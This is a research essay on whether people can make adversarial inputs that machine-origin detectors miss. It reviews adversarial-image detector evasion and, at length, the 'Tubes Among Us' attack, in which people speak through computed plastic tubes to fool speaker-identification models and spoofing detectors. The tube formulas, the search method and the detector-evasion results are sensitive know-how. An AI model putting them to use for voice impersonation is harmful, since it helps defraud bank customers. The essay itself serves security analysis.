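# Whether people can make adversarial inputs that detectors of machine-made content miss

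## Detectors that treat machine origin as the sign of an attack

An adversarial input is one that someone makes on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The model may label photographs, match a voice to a name, compare a face with a passport picture or sort spam from ordinary mail. All such models also make mistakes on innocent inputs, but an adversarial input is intended to cause one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, build their definition on this point, requiring only that an adversary supplied the input.

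An attack on a model that labels images is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder, and they matter more when a model controls access, because a thief who wants one person's bank account gains nothing if the system takes him for a random customer. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of tries.

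Defenders can harden the model by training it to give the right output even on adversarial inputs, or they can leave it unchanged and place a detector in front of it that rejects suspicious inputs. Many detectors, especially for speech, apply a machine-origin test. They check whether a machine produced, altered or played the input, and they let inputs of human origin through. This protects the model only to the extent that people cannot make effective adversarial inputs themselves.

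### The turn from hardening to detection

Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence to date could classify adversarial images correctly, so researchers had begun trying to detect and reject them instead. An attacker makes such an image by changing the pixels of a natural image too slightly for a person to notice. Detectors looked for statistical traces of the change. Some used a second neural network trained on natural and altered images. Others compared the statistics of the pixels, or of the values inside the classifier, with those of natural images, or checked whether the label stayed the same when they randomly varied the classifier's internal computations.

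Carlini and Wagner attacked ten of these detectors, drawn from seven papers, with up to three levels of attacker knowledge. Six of the ten were much weaker than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in place. An attacker with full knowledge beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

These attacks use a program to search for the smallest change to an image that makes the target label win. Carlini and Wagner changed the quantity that the program minimises so that it also penalised images the detector would flag. The search then found images that got the target label and evaded the detector. One detector, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with about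 10% more distortion. Gilmer and colleagues give the general reason. As long as an attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed population of inputs, which a defender can sample and learn to recognise. Once the attacker adapts to the detector, the population is no longer fixed.

The more important finding for machine-origin tests is that an apparent mark of an attack can depend on the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial images differ from natural ones in their last principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, but traced it to the dataset's layout. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attack program had raised them slightly. On CIFAR-10,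 a set of small colour photographs, the difference disappeared. Another detector measured how typical an image was of its class, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from regular ones.

A theorem later made these failures less surprising. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, starts from a detector that labels a clean image correctly and, for every altered version within some distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. From it he constructs a classifier that gives the right label for every alteration within ε/2:

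- If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label.
- If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the clean original lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector's labels are right. The search is far too slow to use in practice, so Tramèr offers the result as a way to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any that exists.

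Both results apply to detectors that read the pixels the attacker controls. They apply less directly to detectors with a second source of evidence, such as a sensor that detects a physical device in the room. Defenders of voice systems have many such sources.

### What the tests measure

Speaker identification determines which of the enrolled people is speaking, while speaker verification accepts or rejects one claimed identity, as when a bank's customer gives a name and then talks. The introduction to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a public database for testing defences, lists four classes of attack on verification. In impersonation, a person alters their own voice to resemble someone else's. The other three need a machine: replay of a recording, speech synthesis, and voice conversion, in which software turns one person's speech into another's.

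A loudspeaker can be detected by the changing magnetic field it produces as it plays sound. Current in a coil of wire creates this field, a permanent magnet pushes and pulls the coil, and a diaphragm attached to the coil moves the air. In *MagLive*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a smartphone's built-in magnetometer to record how the field changes while a person speaks or a loudspeaker plays speech into the phone. Other researchers analyze only the sound and look for distortions that imperfect loudspeaker hardware adds.

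Synthetic and converted speech can carry traces of its origin before any loudspeaker plays it. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) describes spoofing countermeasures as classifiers that rely partly on artefacts present only when a computer was involved in making the sample. Other tests look for physical signs of a live speaker, such as puffs of breath on the microphone, the pressure of air from the mouth, and movements of the lips or chest. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses radar to detect throat vibration and compares it with the sound.

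Tests that look for synthesis, conversion or loudspeakers are usually called spoofing detection, and those that establish that a living person is present and producing the signal are called liveness detection. Researchers do not use the terms consistently; Sun and colleagues, for example, call their system liveness detection although it recognises the loudspeaker.

Image detectors of the kind that Carlini and Wagner broke rely only on statistics. They test for machine origin in a weaker sense, by treating unnatural numbers as evidence that a program was involved.

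### Counting a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each input a score, and whoever runs it sets a threshold. Imagine 100 genuine inputs and 100 attacks, scored from 0 (surely a machine) to 1 (surely a person), with a detector that passes everything at or above the threshold. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine inputs that it flags as attacks. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attacks that it passes as genuine. With invented numbers:

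| Threshold | Genuine inputs flagged (FRR) | Attacks passed (FAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 100 (3%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| 0.6 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| 0.8 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more honest customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. It is useful for comparing detectors quickly, and is 6% here, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some researchers also report the FAR at an FRR of zero (the top row of the table), which is the share of attacks a bank would let in if it turned away no honest callers. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never flags a natural input, or worthless if it catches attacks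 by flagging many natural inputs too.

The magnetometer test does well by these measures. Sun and colleagues recorded 20 students speaking digits and voice commands, then replayed the recordings through eight devices, from phones to smart speakers, to produce 8,000 attack samples. The test had an average FAR of 0.36%, an FRR of 1.62% and an EER of 0.77%, with the source of the sound within a few centimetres of the phone. They also tried two more elaborate attacks, one of which reshapes the spectrum to cancel out a loudspeaker's distortion. The detector caught all 200 samples of each, since a loudspeaker still had to play them. This is better evidence of a lasting trace than there has been for the image detectors, though the sample of students was small and the attackers did not try to shield the loudspeaker's magnet.

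But a FAR covers only the attacks in the test. In this test, every attack sample was played through a loudspeaker, and none of the 20 participants tried to sound like another. The 0.36% therefore doesn't cover human impersonators, and Sun and colleagues have a reason for leaving them out.

### The argument, and the premise about people

Laid out in steps, the case for trusting a machine-origin test runs as follows:

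1. Attackers use machines to make or play adversarial inputs.
2. Machines leave traces that a detector can measure.
3. People cannot make targeted adversarial inputs themselves.
4. So an input of human origin is safe to pass on.

The history of image detectors shows that some machine traces vanish when the attacker knows what the detector measures. *Tubes Among Us* (Ahmed, Wani and colleagues, 2023) points out that current defences also "implicitly assume" that people are incapable of meaningful, targeted attacks. That assumption can fail even if every machine leaves a perfect trace.

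Some defenders explicitly dismiss human impersonation as a threat. Sun and colleagues define it as mimicking a target's timbre and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) without machines. They state that the best voice authentication systems withstand such attacks, which "do not pose a real threat", and they consider loudspeakers the more realistic danger. Kassis and Hengartner, who write as attackers, dismiss impersonation in nearly the same words.

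There is a good reason for this, which Kassis and Hengartner take from *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, a survey of attacks on voice systems by Das, Tian and colleagues (2020). Das and colleagues explain that impersonators tend to produce vocal caricatures, copying what a human audience notices, such as accent, pronunciation, melody and choice of words. Verification systems rely more on fine detail in the spectrum of the sound. Much of that detail depends on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, which a mimic can alter only within limits. An imitation that impresses an audience may therefore barely change the measurements that matter to the system. Synthesis programs don't have this limitation, because their makers tune them against spectral measurements.

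The survey draws a milder conclusion from this than others have. Das and colleagues call impersonation "not a consistent approach", but an attack that works only now and then can still threaten a bank that lets callers try again. The introduction to *ASVspoof 2019* is also more cautious, with the vulnerability of verification systems to impersonation described as one that "remains somewhat uncertain". The database contains synthesised, converted and replayed speech alongside genuine recordings, so a detector trained on it gets no examples of attacks by human impostors. Uncertainty about impersonation at the start of a research programme can in this way lead researchers to leave it out of the data.

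Recent papers differ on whether they consider human impostors. *VoxAnchor* covers attackers who synthesise speech, inject it into the software or play it through a loudspeaker, but not a person who speaks live. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a study of an attack on speaker verification, calls liveness detection "a strong and practically relevant defense" and does not try to get past it. *AuthGlass* (2025), which describes a voice system for smart glasses, includes a thief who puts on the stolen glasses and talks as one of its four scenarios. It accepts that the thief may pass the liveness test, because the speech is live, and relies on the speaker check to stop him.

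### Two tests at once

The stolen glasses show where the premise about people does its work. A protected voice system runs two tests, and an attack has to pass both with one and the same input. In the notation of logic, an input x that claims the identity u succeeds only if

speaker model accepts (x, u) ∧ detector passes (x).

Kassis and Hengartner describe a longer version, which adds a check that the caller spoke the right words and a human listener who may review the case. In the two-part version, the detector is there to stop synthetic voices that may pass the speaker model, and the speaker model is there to stop live mimics, who pass the detector.

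Suppose that a speaker model accepts 80 of 100 synthetic imitations and that the detector passes 2 of 100. If the two errors are independent, about 1.6 attacks in 100 succeed, so the detector has reduced successful attacks by a factor of 50. It offers little protection against a person imitating the target live, because it is designed to pass live speech. With a false rejection rate (FRR) of 2%, it passes 98 of 100 live inputs. If the speaker model mistakes a mimic for the target once in 100 tries, about 1 attack in 100 succeeds, and nearly all of the protection comes from the speaker model. If people could raise that figure to 60 in 100 by some physical means, while the detector still scored their speech as ordinary live speech, almost 59 attacks in 100 would succeed and the detector would provide almost no protection.

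So the claim that "impersonation is no threat" is about the speaker model, and a detector's EER of 0.77% does not support it. To test the claim, an experimenter needs to have people carry out attacks against the speaker model and the detector together. An attack that fools the speaker model alone might still be caught by the detector, and a high FAR for the detector alone doesn't show that the inputs it accepted would have fooled the speaker model.

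### Who designs the input, and who carries it out

The claim that people cannot make targeted attacks can mean that human design is impossible (people cannot work out what the input should be) or that human execution is (people cannot physically produce it). A mimic does both, but an attack can easily involve only one. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a program designs the attack by computing the dimensions of a tube, and a person executes it by speaking through the tube. Someone who lays out an advertisement as a picture to get it past a spam filter designs the attack himself and has a computer execute it.

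A machine-origin test detects whether a machine carried out the input. The magnetometer responds to the coil in a loudspeaker, whoever chose the sound, and detects nothing when a person speaks from a computed plan. Whether an input gets past the detector therefore depends on whether a person carries it out. Whether people can also design the input affects how many of them could attack. Computing a plan takes a program, some skill and usually many queries to the model or a copy of it, none of which people need if they can devise the input by judgement or by trial and error.

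The premise is appealing largely because of the attacks that researchers studied first, which change thousands of pixels, each by an invisible and precisely calculated amount. Nobody can do that by hand. Gilmer and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs need not take this form. They sorted attackers by whether they must preserve given content, must avoid looking suspicious, or face no restriction. They then looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and in 2018 they could not find a compelling example.

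Gilmer and colleagues give everyday examples. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to escape automatic matching, and the viewers do not mind. Spammers compose images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A person on a watch list can wear any disguise that a guard would take for a normal face. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Not all of these attacks are targeted, and Gilmer and colleagues did not measure how often they work. But the examples do show that when changes need not be invisible, ordinary means such as make-up, a pen, a changed voice or different wording are worth considering. Whether these can hit a chosen target has to be tested by experiment.

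### Machine origin as a proxy and as the thing itself

A bank that verifies customers by voice wants to keep impostors out, and its spoofing detector treats machine-made speech as a sign of an impostor. This proxy can fail in both directions. Kassis and Hengartner note that developers of speech synthesis mostly have benign purposes, such as helping people with disabilities. Even a detector that recognizes machine-made speech perfectly will reject an honest customer who talks through a speech synthesizer, and it will let through an impostor who uses his own voice.

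Other detectors are meant to identify machine origin itself. A teacher who runs an essay through a detector of AI-written text wants to know whether a program wrote it. If a student wrote it, the detector is right to pass it, whatever the student's motives or the quality of the essay. A purely human text therefore cannot count as an attack on such a detector. The hard cases are texts of mixed origin, such as AI-written text that a person has edited, where part of the dispute is over the right answer.

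## Speaking through a tube to be identified as someone else

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether people can make adversarial inputs to speaker identification models. In their attack, Mystique, a person speaks through a plastic tube, which changes the sound enough for the model to identify the speaker as someone else. The speech comes directly from a living person rather than a loudspeaker.

The idea grew out of trials in which the team spoke through their hands or into a box and found that speaker models behaved unexpectedly, according to *Down the tubes*, an account by the lead researchers' university, the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Shimaa Ahmed, working during the pandemic quarantine, then tried cardboard paper towel tubes. The group later moved to PVC pipe from a hardware store.

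The attacker wants the model to identify him as one particular enrolled person. He needs no recording of that person's voice. He has black-box access and can read the model's scores as well as its label. He interacts with the system only by sound, so nobody sees the tube, and he does not try to fool human listeners.

### The voice as a source and a filter

Phoneticians describe speech as a source followed by a filter. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, which produces a buzz. Its lowest frequency is the pitch of the voice, and it also contains harmonics at whole multiples of that frequency. The throat, mouth and nose then filter the buzz, strengthening the frequencies at which they resonate and weakening others. Movements of the tongue and lips change this filter from one speech sound to the next, while the speaker's anatomy gives it a character of its own. If G(f) is the spectrum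 of the buzz and V(f) the filter of the vocal tract, the spectrum of the speech is

S(f) = V(f) · G(f).

A common model treats the vocal tract as a row of short tubes of different widths. A plastic tube in front of the mouth adds one more to the row, so that the microphone receives

S(f) = T(f) · V(f) · G(f),

where T(f) is the filter of the added tube. The speaker model has no separate measurement of the person's throat and must judge the voice from the product. A mimic can only change V and G, and his anatomy limits how far. With a tube he can change the product while speaking normally.

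### Which frequencies a tube strengthens

A tube that is open at both ends resonates when half a wavelength of sound fits its length. The lowest resonance would be at c/2L, where c is the speed of sound and L the length, but the air just outside the openings moves too, and the tube behaves as if it were slightly longer. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use a formula with a correction, taken from measurements, that depends on the diameter d:

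f0 = c / 2(L + 0.8d)

The speed of sound in dry air is 20.05√T metres per second, with T the temperature in kelvin, which gives about 343 m/s at 20 °C. The shortest of the six single tubes in the study was 40.6 cm long and 3.45 cm wide, so

f0 = 343.3 / (2 × (0.406 + 0.8 × 0.0345)) = 343.3 / 0.867 ≈ 396 Hz.

The paper's table lists 402 Hz. A warmer room would explain part of the gap, and the researchers adjusted their model for a mismatch of about 1% between the formula and their measurements. The tube also resonates at whole multiples of f0, here near 800 Hz, 1,200 Hz and so on.

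The quality factor, Q, describes how narrow a band the tube strengthens around each of these frequencies. A tube loses sound energy through its openings and to friction along its walls, and the smaller these losses, the higher the Q and the narrower the band. The band's width is roughly the frequency divided by Q. The 40.6 cm tube has a Q of 58, so its lowest band is about 7 Hz wide. Ahmed and colleagues found that Q falls at higher resonances and divided it by the fourth root of the harmonic's number, which makes Q at the sixteenth resonance half its value at the first.

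The researchers simulate a tube on a computer with a set of band-pass filters, each of which lets through frequencies near its centre and weakens the rest. They place one filter at each resonance, add the filters together to get T(f), multiply the spectrum of a speech recording by T(f), and convert the result back into sound. The tube's length and diameter alone determine all the filters. To check the simulation, the researchers played a tone that rose from 100 to 3,700 Hz through the 40.6 cm tube, and the resonances appeared at the frequencies the formula predicted.

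The researchers explain why this misleads a speaker model mainly in terms of pitch. A program that estimates pitch finds the set of evenly spaced harmonics that best fits the sound. A tube weakens some harmonics, so the program may estimate a different pitch even though the vocal folds vibrate as before. When the researchers played 2,060 recordings through three tubes, the tubes' parameters accounted for about 55% of the variation in the pitch shift. This is fair evidence that tubes shift the estimated pitch systematically, but weaker evidence that the shift causes the model to identify the speaker as a particular victim, because a tube also reshapes the rest of the spectrum.

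### A program chooses the tube

Ahmed and colleagues attacked two speaker-identification models. Both are neural networks that turn an utterance into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and then score every enrolled person. The x-vector model had 250 enrolled speakers, and ECAPA-TDNN, from the open-source speech toolkit SpeechBrain, had 7,205. The enrolled speakers were celebrities from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube. Both models identified 98 to 99% of test recordings correctly.

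To find a suitable tube, a program passes a recording of the attacker's ordinary voice through a simulated tube, submits the result to the speaker model, and reads the intended victim's score. The program starts with random tubes and makes new candidates by adding a scaled difference between two tubes to the best one so far. It keeps a new candidate if the victim's score goes up. This method, called differential evolution, can be used without knowing the model's internals. The simulated attack succeeds once the victim has the highest score of all enrolled speakers.

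For a single tube, the program considered resonances from 50 to 1,000 Hz in steps of 10 and Q values from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. These 1,920 combinations correspond to tubes 10 cm to 3 m long and 1 to 15 cm wide, and a computer can try them all in a few minutes. Differential evolution found 46% of the reachable victims within 100 queries to the model and 55% within 250. The attack can adjust only these two numbers, whereas an attack on an image can adjust thousands of pixels separately. This limits how many people an attacker can impersonate, but it also allows a person to carry out the attack with a piece of pipe.

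An attacker may be able to get the scores the search needs, or do without them. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* notes that many verification services return more than a plain yes or no, and assumes that an attacker has full control of a check that runs on his own device. Ahmed and colleagues add that an attacker could try every tube instead of using scores, though this would take longer. The queries may be a bigger problem than the scores. In the experiments, the program sent its simulated recordings straight to the speaker model. Against a live service, each query would be a login attempt, and a spoofing detector might reject the computer-processed sound before it reached the speaker model. An attacker would be better off searching on a copy of the model. Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work a version of the search that uses estimated pitch instead of the model.

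### How many people an attacker could impersonate

To measure the attack's reach, the researchers used 91 VoxCeleb speakers as simulated attackers, each with 20 recordings that both models had identified correctly. They allowed one tube or two joined end to end. Two tubes offer a wider choice of filters because they have three adjustable parameters (the two lengths and the ratio of the cross-sections).

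On average, an attacker could be identified as 500 of the 7,205 people enrolled in the SpeechBrain model (about 7%) and 137 of the 250 enrolled in the x-vector model (about 55%). These figures were computed without anyone speaking through a tube. The gap does not show that the x-vector model is eight times weaker, because the models differ in design and audio sampling rate, and a distorted voice has far fewer other identities it could be matched to when only 250 people are enrolled.

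The 7% figure is more serious if the attacker will accept any account, because there are 500 to choose from. An attacker who is after one particular customer has about a one in 14 chance that at least one tube in the search will work.

Attackers were 80% more successful at impersonating enrolled speakers of their own sex. Science News Explores' *Talking through a tube can trick AI* reports that a tube rarely made the model mistake a male-sounding voice for a woman's, or the reverse. The most effective tubes had a lowest resonance of 400 Hz or less and a Q of at least 50. That frequency range includes the usual pitch of adult voices, about 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 260 Hz for women.

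The search also led to different victims when the same attacker said a different sentence. Ahmed and colleagues give two reasons: speaker models do not fully separate a voice from the words spoken, and a tube can only act on the frequencies that a sentence contains. The attack therefore suits systems that let callers say whatever they like, because the attacker can prepare a sentence together with its tube. A system that asked for a new random phrase each time would make planning harder, though the researchers did not test this.

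### From the simulation to real tubes

The researchers tested real tubes with recordings before moving to live speech. A phone played 800 utterances by 40 VoxCeleb speakers through each of six PVC tubes. For the 40.6 cm tube and the SpeechBrain model, the simulation had predicted 238 impersonations. The real tube produced 158, of which 111 had been predicted. In the other 47, the model identified the speaker as someone the simulation had not predicted, so these would not help an attacker who needs to plan for one victim.

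Across all six tubes and both models, 39% to 62% of the predicted impersonations succeeded, with an average of 48%. Elsewhere the paper gives 61% for this test, which is close to the best tube's figure. When the researchers repeated the recordings six times, 84% of the model's outputs stayed the same, so chance variation explains only part of the shortfall. The rest probably comes from simplifications in the simulation. Three two-tube structures had success rates of 50%, 67% and 100%, but the paper doesn't give the counts behind these percentages.

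For the live study, the team recruited 14 people aged 18 to 30. Each first read 50 sentences without a tube. The program calculated from these recordings that, with a single tube, a participant could reach an average of 163 identities on the SpeechBrain model and 117 on the x-vector model. The researchers then picked three tubes that appeared in every participant's predicted attacks. Participants read the 50 sentences again through each tube, after being told to keep the same speaking style and not to press their lips against the opening.

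| Tube (length × diameter) | Lowest resonance | Q | Predicted attacks that worked live, mean of 14 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 × 5.2 cm | 191 Hz | 77 | 55% |
| 99.4 × 3.45 cm | 171 Hz | 64 | 62% |
| 154 × 5.2 cm | 110 Hz | 76 | 67% |

The average over all tubes and participants was 61.6%. The least successful participant managed 35% and the most successful 78%.

The 61.6% is the share of impersonations predicted by the simulation that also worked when the person spoke through the real tube. It excludes every victim for whom the program found no suitable tube, so it is not the chance of impersonating a chosen person. For a participant and a celebrity picked at random from the 7,205, the chance that a suitable single tube exists is 163 in 7,205, or 2.3%. If the live success rate held for every such tube, the overall chance would be about 1.4%. The same calculation gives about 29% for the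 model with 250 speakers.

Later accounts have reported these results less clearly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison said the attack worked on "60% of voices in a test set of 91 speakers", but those 91 were the simulated attackers, and the 60% comes from the live study. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists the result as "60% (Targeted)", which readers could easily mistake for the chance of impersonating any target. Ahmed more carefully told Science News Explores that each participant could impersonate "some of the celebrities".

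The individual rates also seem to rest on few cases. Many match simple fractions, such as 9 of 11 or 1 of 10, which suggests roughly ten predicted attacks for each person and tube. When Ahmed and colleagues write that the attack impersonates more than 100 victims at rates of up to 78.7%, they combine a computed victim count for tubes of all sizes with live results from three tubes. The 78.7% comes from a variant in which they adjusted the simulation to each participant's voice. The adjustment raised the rate for nine people and lowered it for five, in one case from 66% to 43%, and the average stayed at about 60%.

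### The same people without a tube

Twelve of the 14 participants also tried to impersonate celebrities with their voices alone. They watched videos of each target for 5 to 20 minutes, until they felt ready, and then made five attempts in their own words. Each participant took on as many targets as they were willing to try, which ranged from one to eight.

The participants succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts, or 6.2%. This rate is low, but it is well above what random misidentification would produce among hundreds or thousands of enrolled speakers. Two people produced 11 of the 14 successes, with rates of 24% and 25%, and the researchers noticed that these two could capture a target's accent and pitch. Three others succeeded once each, and seven never did.

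The tube succeeded about ten times as often as the unaided voice (61.6% against 6.2%), but the comparison favoured the tube. The researchers chose the mimics' targets from among the people whom the tube attack had successfully impersonated. The tube's rate also counts only impersonations that a program had predicted would work, while nobody checked in advance which celebrities each mimic had a chance of matching. The program could use the model's scores, whereas the mimics had only videos. A fairer test would have let each participant practise on the celebrities whose scores were closest to their natural voice, with feedback after every try. The study does show that people without training or feedback rarely hit a target that a tube could reach. Its participants were not chosen for their talent, so the results reveal little about skilled mimics.

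### A computed plan and a human voice

The abstract of *Tubes Among Us* claims that a person can produce adversarial inputs "directly with little cost and supervision". People did carry out the attack with their live voices, by reading sentences into a tube, but they were following a plan that a program had computed. The program worked out which tubes would lead to which victims by querying the speaker model many times, and the researchers selected three of those tubes.

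In earlier physical attacks on image models, such as printed patterns on glasses or T-shirts, a program designs a digital pattern that a printer then has to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues contrast this with their own search, which only considers changes that a tube can make. This restriction makes the plan much easier to carry out by hand, but it does not transfer the design to the person.

In the test with recordings, a single tube led the models to mistake each speaker for about five other people on average, depending on what was said. Anyone who talks through a tube of a suitable size may therefore sometimes be misidentified, even without the program. To be identified as a particular person, they would have to try many tubes and sentences and have some way to tell when they were getting closer. The early trials with hands and boxes were improvised like this, but the team reports only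 that the models behaved oddly, not that anyone was identified as a chosen target.

"Little cost" is true of the tube itself. "Supervision" is harder to judge, because the participants needed hardly any but the equipment needed a great deal. The project took about a year, and Ahmed and colleagues mention "lots of unsuccessful trials" in their conference slides. In the final setup, the tube hung from loops inside a wooden box lined with sound-absorbing panels. Without the box, the researchers found it extremely hard to match the tube's measured resonance and Q to the theory. Results also varied from day to day because temperature and humidity change the speed of sound, so the researchers advise calibrating and testing on the same day. By the formula, warming the room from 20 to 30 °C raises the lowest resonance of the 40.6 cm tube from 396 to about 403 Hz, a shift as large as the width of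 the band.

An attacker at home would have neither the box nor the fixed microphone, and the researchers list the static recording environment as a limitation. They did not attack any real account. Telephone banking is their main example of a system at risk, but an ordinary telephone line carries little sound below about 300 Hz, and each of the three tubes in the live study has its lowest resonance under 200 Hz. The higher resonances would get through, but it is not known whether they would be enough for the attack to work.

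### Would verification have stopped it?

The two models in the study identify a speaker from a fixed set of people. They output the enrolled person with the highest score and have no output for a stranger, so they match even an odd-sounding voice to someone. To succeed, an attacker only has to raise the victim's score above everyone else's, even if the match is poor.

Verification, unlike identification, uses a threshold and rejects a caller whose voice is not similar enough to the claimed customer's. Ahmed and colleagues found that the identification model was less confident about speech through a tube than about ordinary speech, with a smaller gap between its two highest scores. They suggest that a model trained to reject uncertain cases would weaken the attack, but they did not test the attack on such a model or on a verification system.

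The usual measure of similarity between two voices is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. SpeechBrain uses this measure for verification with its ECAPA-TDNN model. In successful attacks, the attacker's speech through a tube had an average similarity of 0.34 to 0.43 to the victim's real speech, depending on the tube, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 to the speech of randomly chosen other speakers.

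*speechbrain.inference.speaker module*, the toolkit's documentation by Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues, gives a default threshold of 0.25, above which two recordings count as the same speaker. All six averages are higher, so a good share of the successful attacks would probably have passed verification at that setting too.

This estimate has several weak points. The averages include only attacks that had already succeeded at identification, and many individual scores could be below 0.25 even with an average of 0.34. The paper also doesn't say which of its two models produced the similarities. They probably came from the SpeechBrain model, but the threshold would not apply to a model with a different scale. For example, in *Using spkrec-xvect-voxceleb For Verification (All Comparisons Scores Are High)*, a user of SpeechBrain's own x-vector model reports a score of 0.99 for two different speakers.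 The 0.25 threshold is also only a software library's default, and a bank can choose a stricter one. A threshold of 0.45 would be above every average in the study and presumably stop most of the attacks. It would also falsely reject some additional honest customers, but nobody can say how many without the scores of genuine callers under the same conditions.

Verification could also be easier for the attacker in one respect, because his voice only has to be similar enough to the victim's to reach a threshold. To be identified as the victim on the SpeechBrain model, he has to sound more like the victim through the tube than like any of 7,204 other people. A search for tubes that raise the similarity score itself might find some that the identification experiment missed. The figure of 500 reachable identities could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people he could pass as in verification,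 depending mainly on how strict the threshold is.

### Later work on resonators and speaker models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the tube attack on newer speaker models. Ahmed and colleagues used two models, from 2018 and 2020. In 2023, according to Science News Explores, the team was designing devices with several tubes or twisted shapes, which might change a voice more drastically.

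The closest later experiment has the opposite purpose. *Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoMask, a device meant to protect speakers from having their voices copied through microphones they do not control. EchoMask is a set of small 3D-printed resonators that fits around a microphone and changes the sound before the microphone picks it up, without needing power. The resonators act mainly on frequencies between 300 and 700 Hz. The researchers chose this range because it carries much of the information about a speaker's vocal tract and less of what listeners need to understand the words.

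Sixteen volunteers spoke into eight kinds of microphone fitted with the device. The team used five speaker systems, including ECAPA-TDNN and a commercial product, to compare the recordings with the same people's unaltered speech. On average across the five systems, more than 90% of the recordings scored below 0.25 in similarity and so no longer counted as a match. A single cut-off is a crude measure because the systems' scales can differ so much. Even so, the result supports the physical basis of the tube attack with other speakers and a different resonator, by showing that a passive object in front of a microphone can greatly change how a speaker model scores a live voice. It also suggests that the effect does not require unnatural-sounding speech, since listeners rated the altered recordings above 4 out of 5 for naturalness.

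EchoMask makes people unrecognisable, but Ning and colleagues did not try to make anyone pass for a chosen person. Their design would hinder impersonation, which needs the resonance to stay at the frequency the program set. A small sliding block inside each resonator shifts its frequency as the user moves, so that an eavesdropper cannot work out the distortion and undo it.

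## What spoofing detectors made of speech through a tube

To see whether speech through a tube would also get past a spoofing detector, Ahmed and colleagues ran recordings of 12 participants from their live study through five detectors. They used the participants' ordinary speech as the genuine inputs and their speech through the three tubes as the attacks. The detectors used only the sound, without a magnetometer, radar or camera.

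### The traces each detector uses

Two of the detectors come from ASVspoof 2021, a public competition in spoofing detection. They share a design, a light convolutional neural network (LCNN), and differ in their training examples. LA-LCNN learned to separate genuine speech from speech that software had synthesised or converted, so it should respond to artefacts of synthesis. PA-LCNN learned to separate genuine speech from recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, so it should respond to the distortions that loudspeakers add. (LA and PA stand for logical access and physical access.)

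The other three are versions of Void, short for "voice liveness detection", which measures how a recording's power is distributed over frequencies. Its premise is that live speech has more power at low frequencies than at high ones, while machine-made speech has a more even spread. Void reduces each recording to 97 measurements of its spectrum, which a classifier uses to judge whether the speech is live. Ahmed and colleagues tried three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two groups of points, an LCNN, and a five-layer neural network. They thought Void was a good candidate for catching the attack because a tube shifts the power of speech towards the tube's resonant frequencies.

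All five had learned from ASVspoof data, which contain no live impostors.

### Most tube speech passed

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted all ordinary speech, a false rejection rate (FRR) of zero. LA-LCNN then accepted 76.7% of the tube recordings, and the other four detectors accepted 92 to 99%. The table gives these percentages, with the equal error rate (EER) in brackets, for the original detectors and for two rounds of retraining.

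| Detector | Original | Retrained on tube recordings | Retrained without the three test tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-LCNN | 76.7% (29.6%) | 19.2% (6.3%) | 22.3% (8.5%) |
| PA-LCNN | 98.9% (31.3%) | 33.9% (7.9%) | 67.8% (14.5%) |
| Void, SVM | 97.7% (62.1%) | 91.6% (36.7%) | 96.1% (48.3%) |
| Void, five-layer network | 91.9% (35.4%) | 86.6% (26.1%) | 92.6% (39.1%) |
| Void, LCNN | 93.0% (32.9%) | 91.0% (27.0%) | 92.6% (27.6%) |

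An FRR of zero is a demanding requirement for a detector, because a single odd-sounding ordinary recording can lower the threshold enough to let in many attacks. At the equal-error threshold, LA-LCNN accepted only 29.6% of the tube recordings, but it also rejected 29.6% of the ordinary speech, which is more than any bank would tolerate. A workable threshold would lie between the zero-FRR and equal-error thresholds, so the share of tube speech accepted would also fall between the shares at those two.

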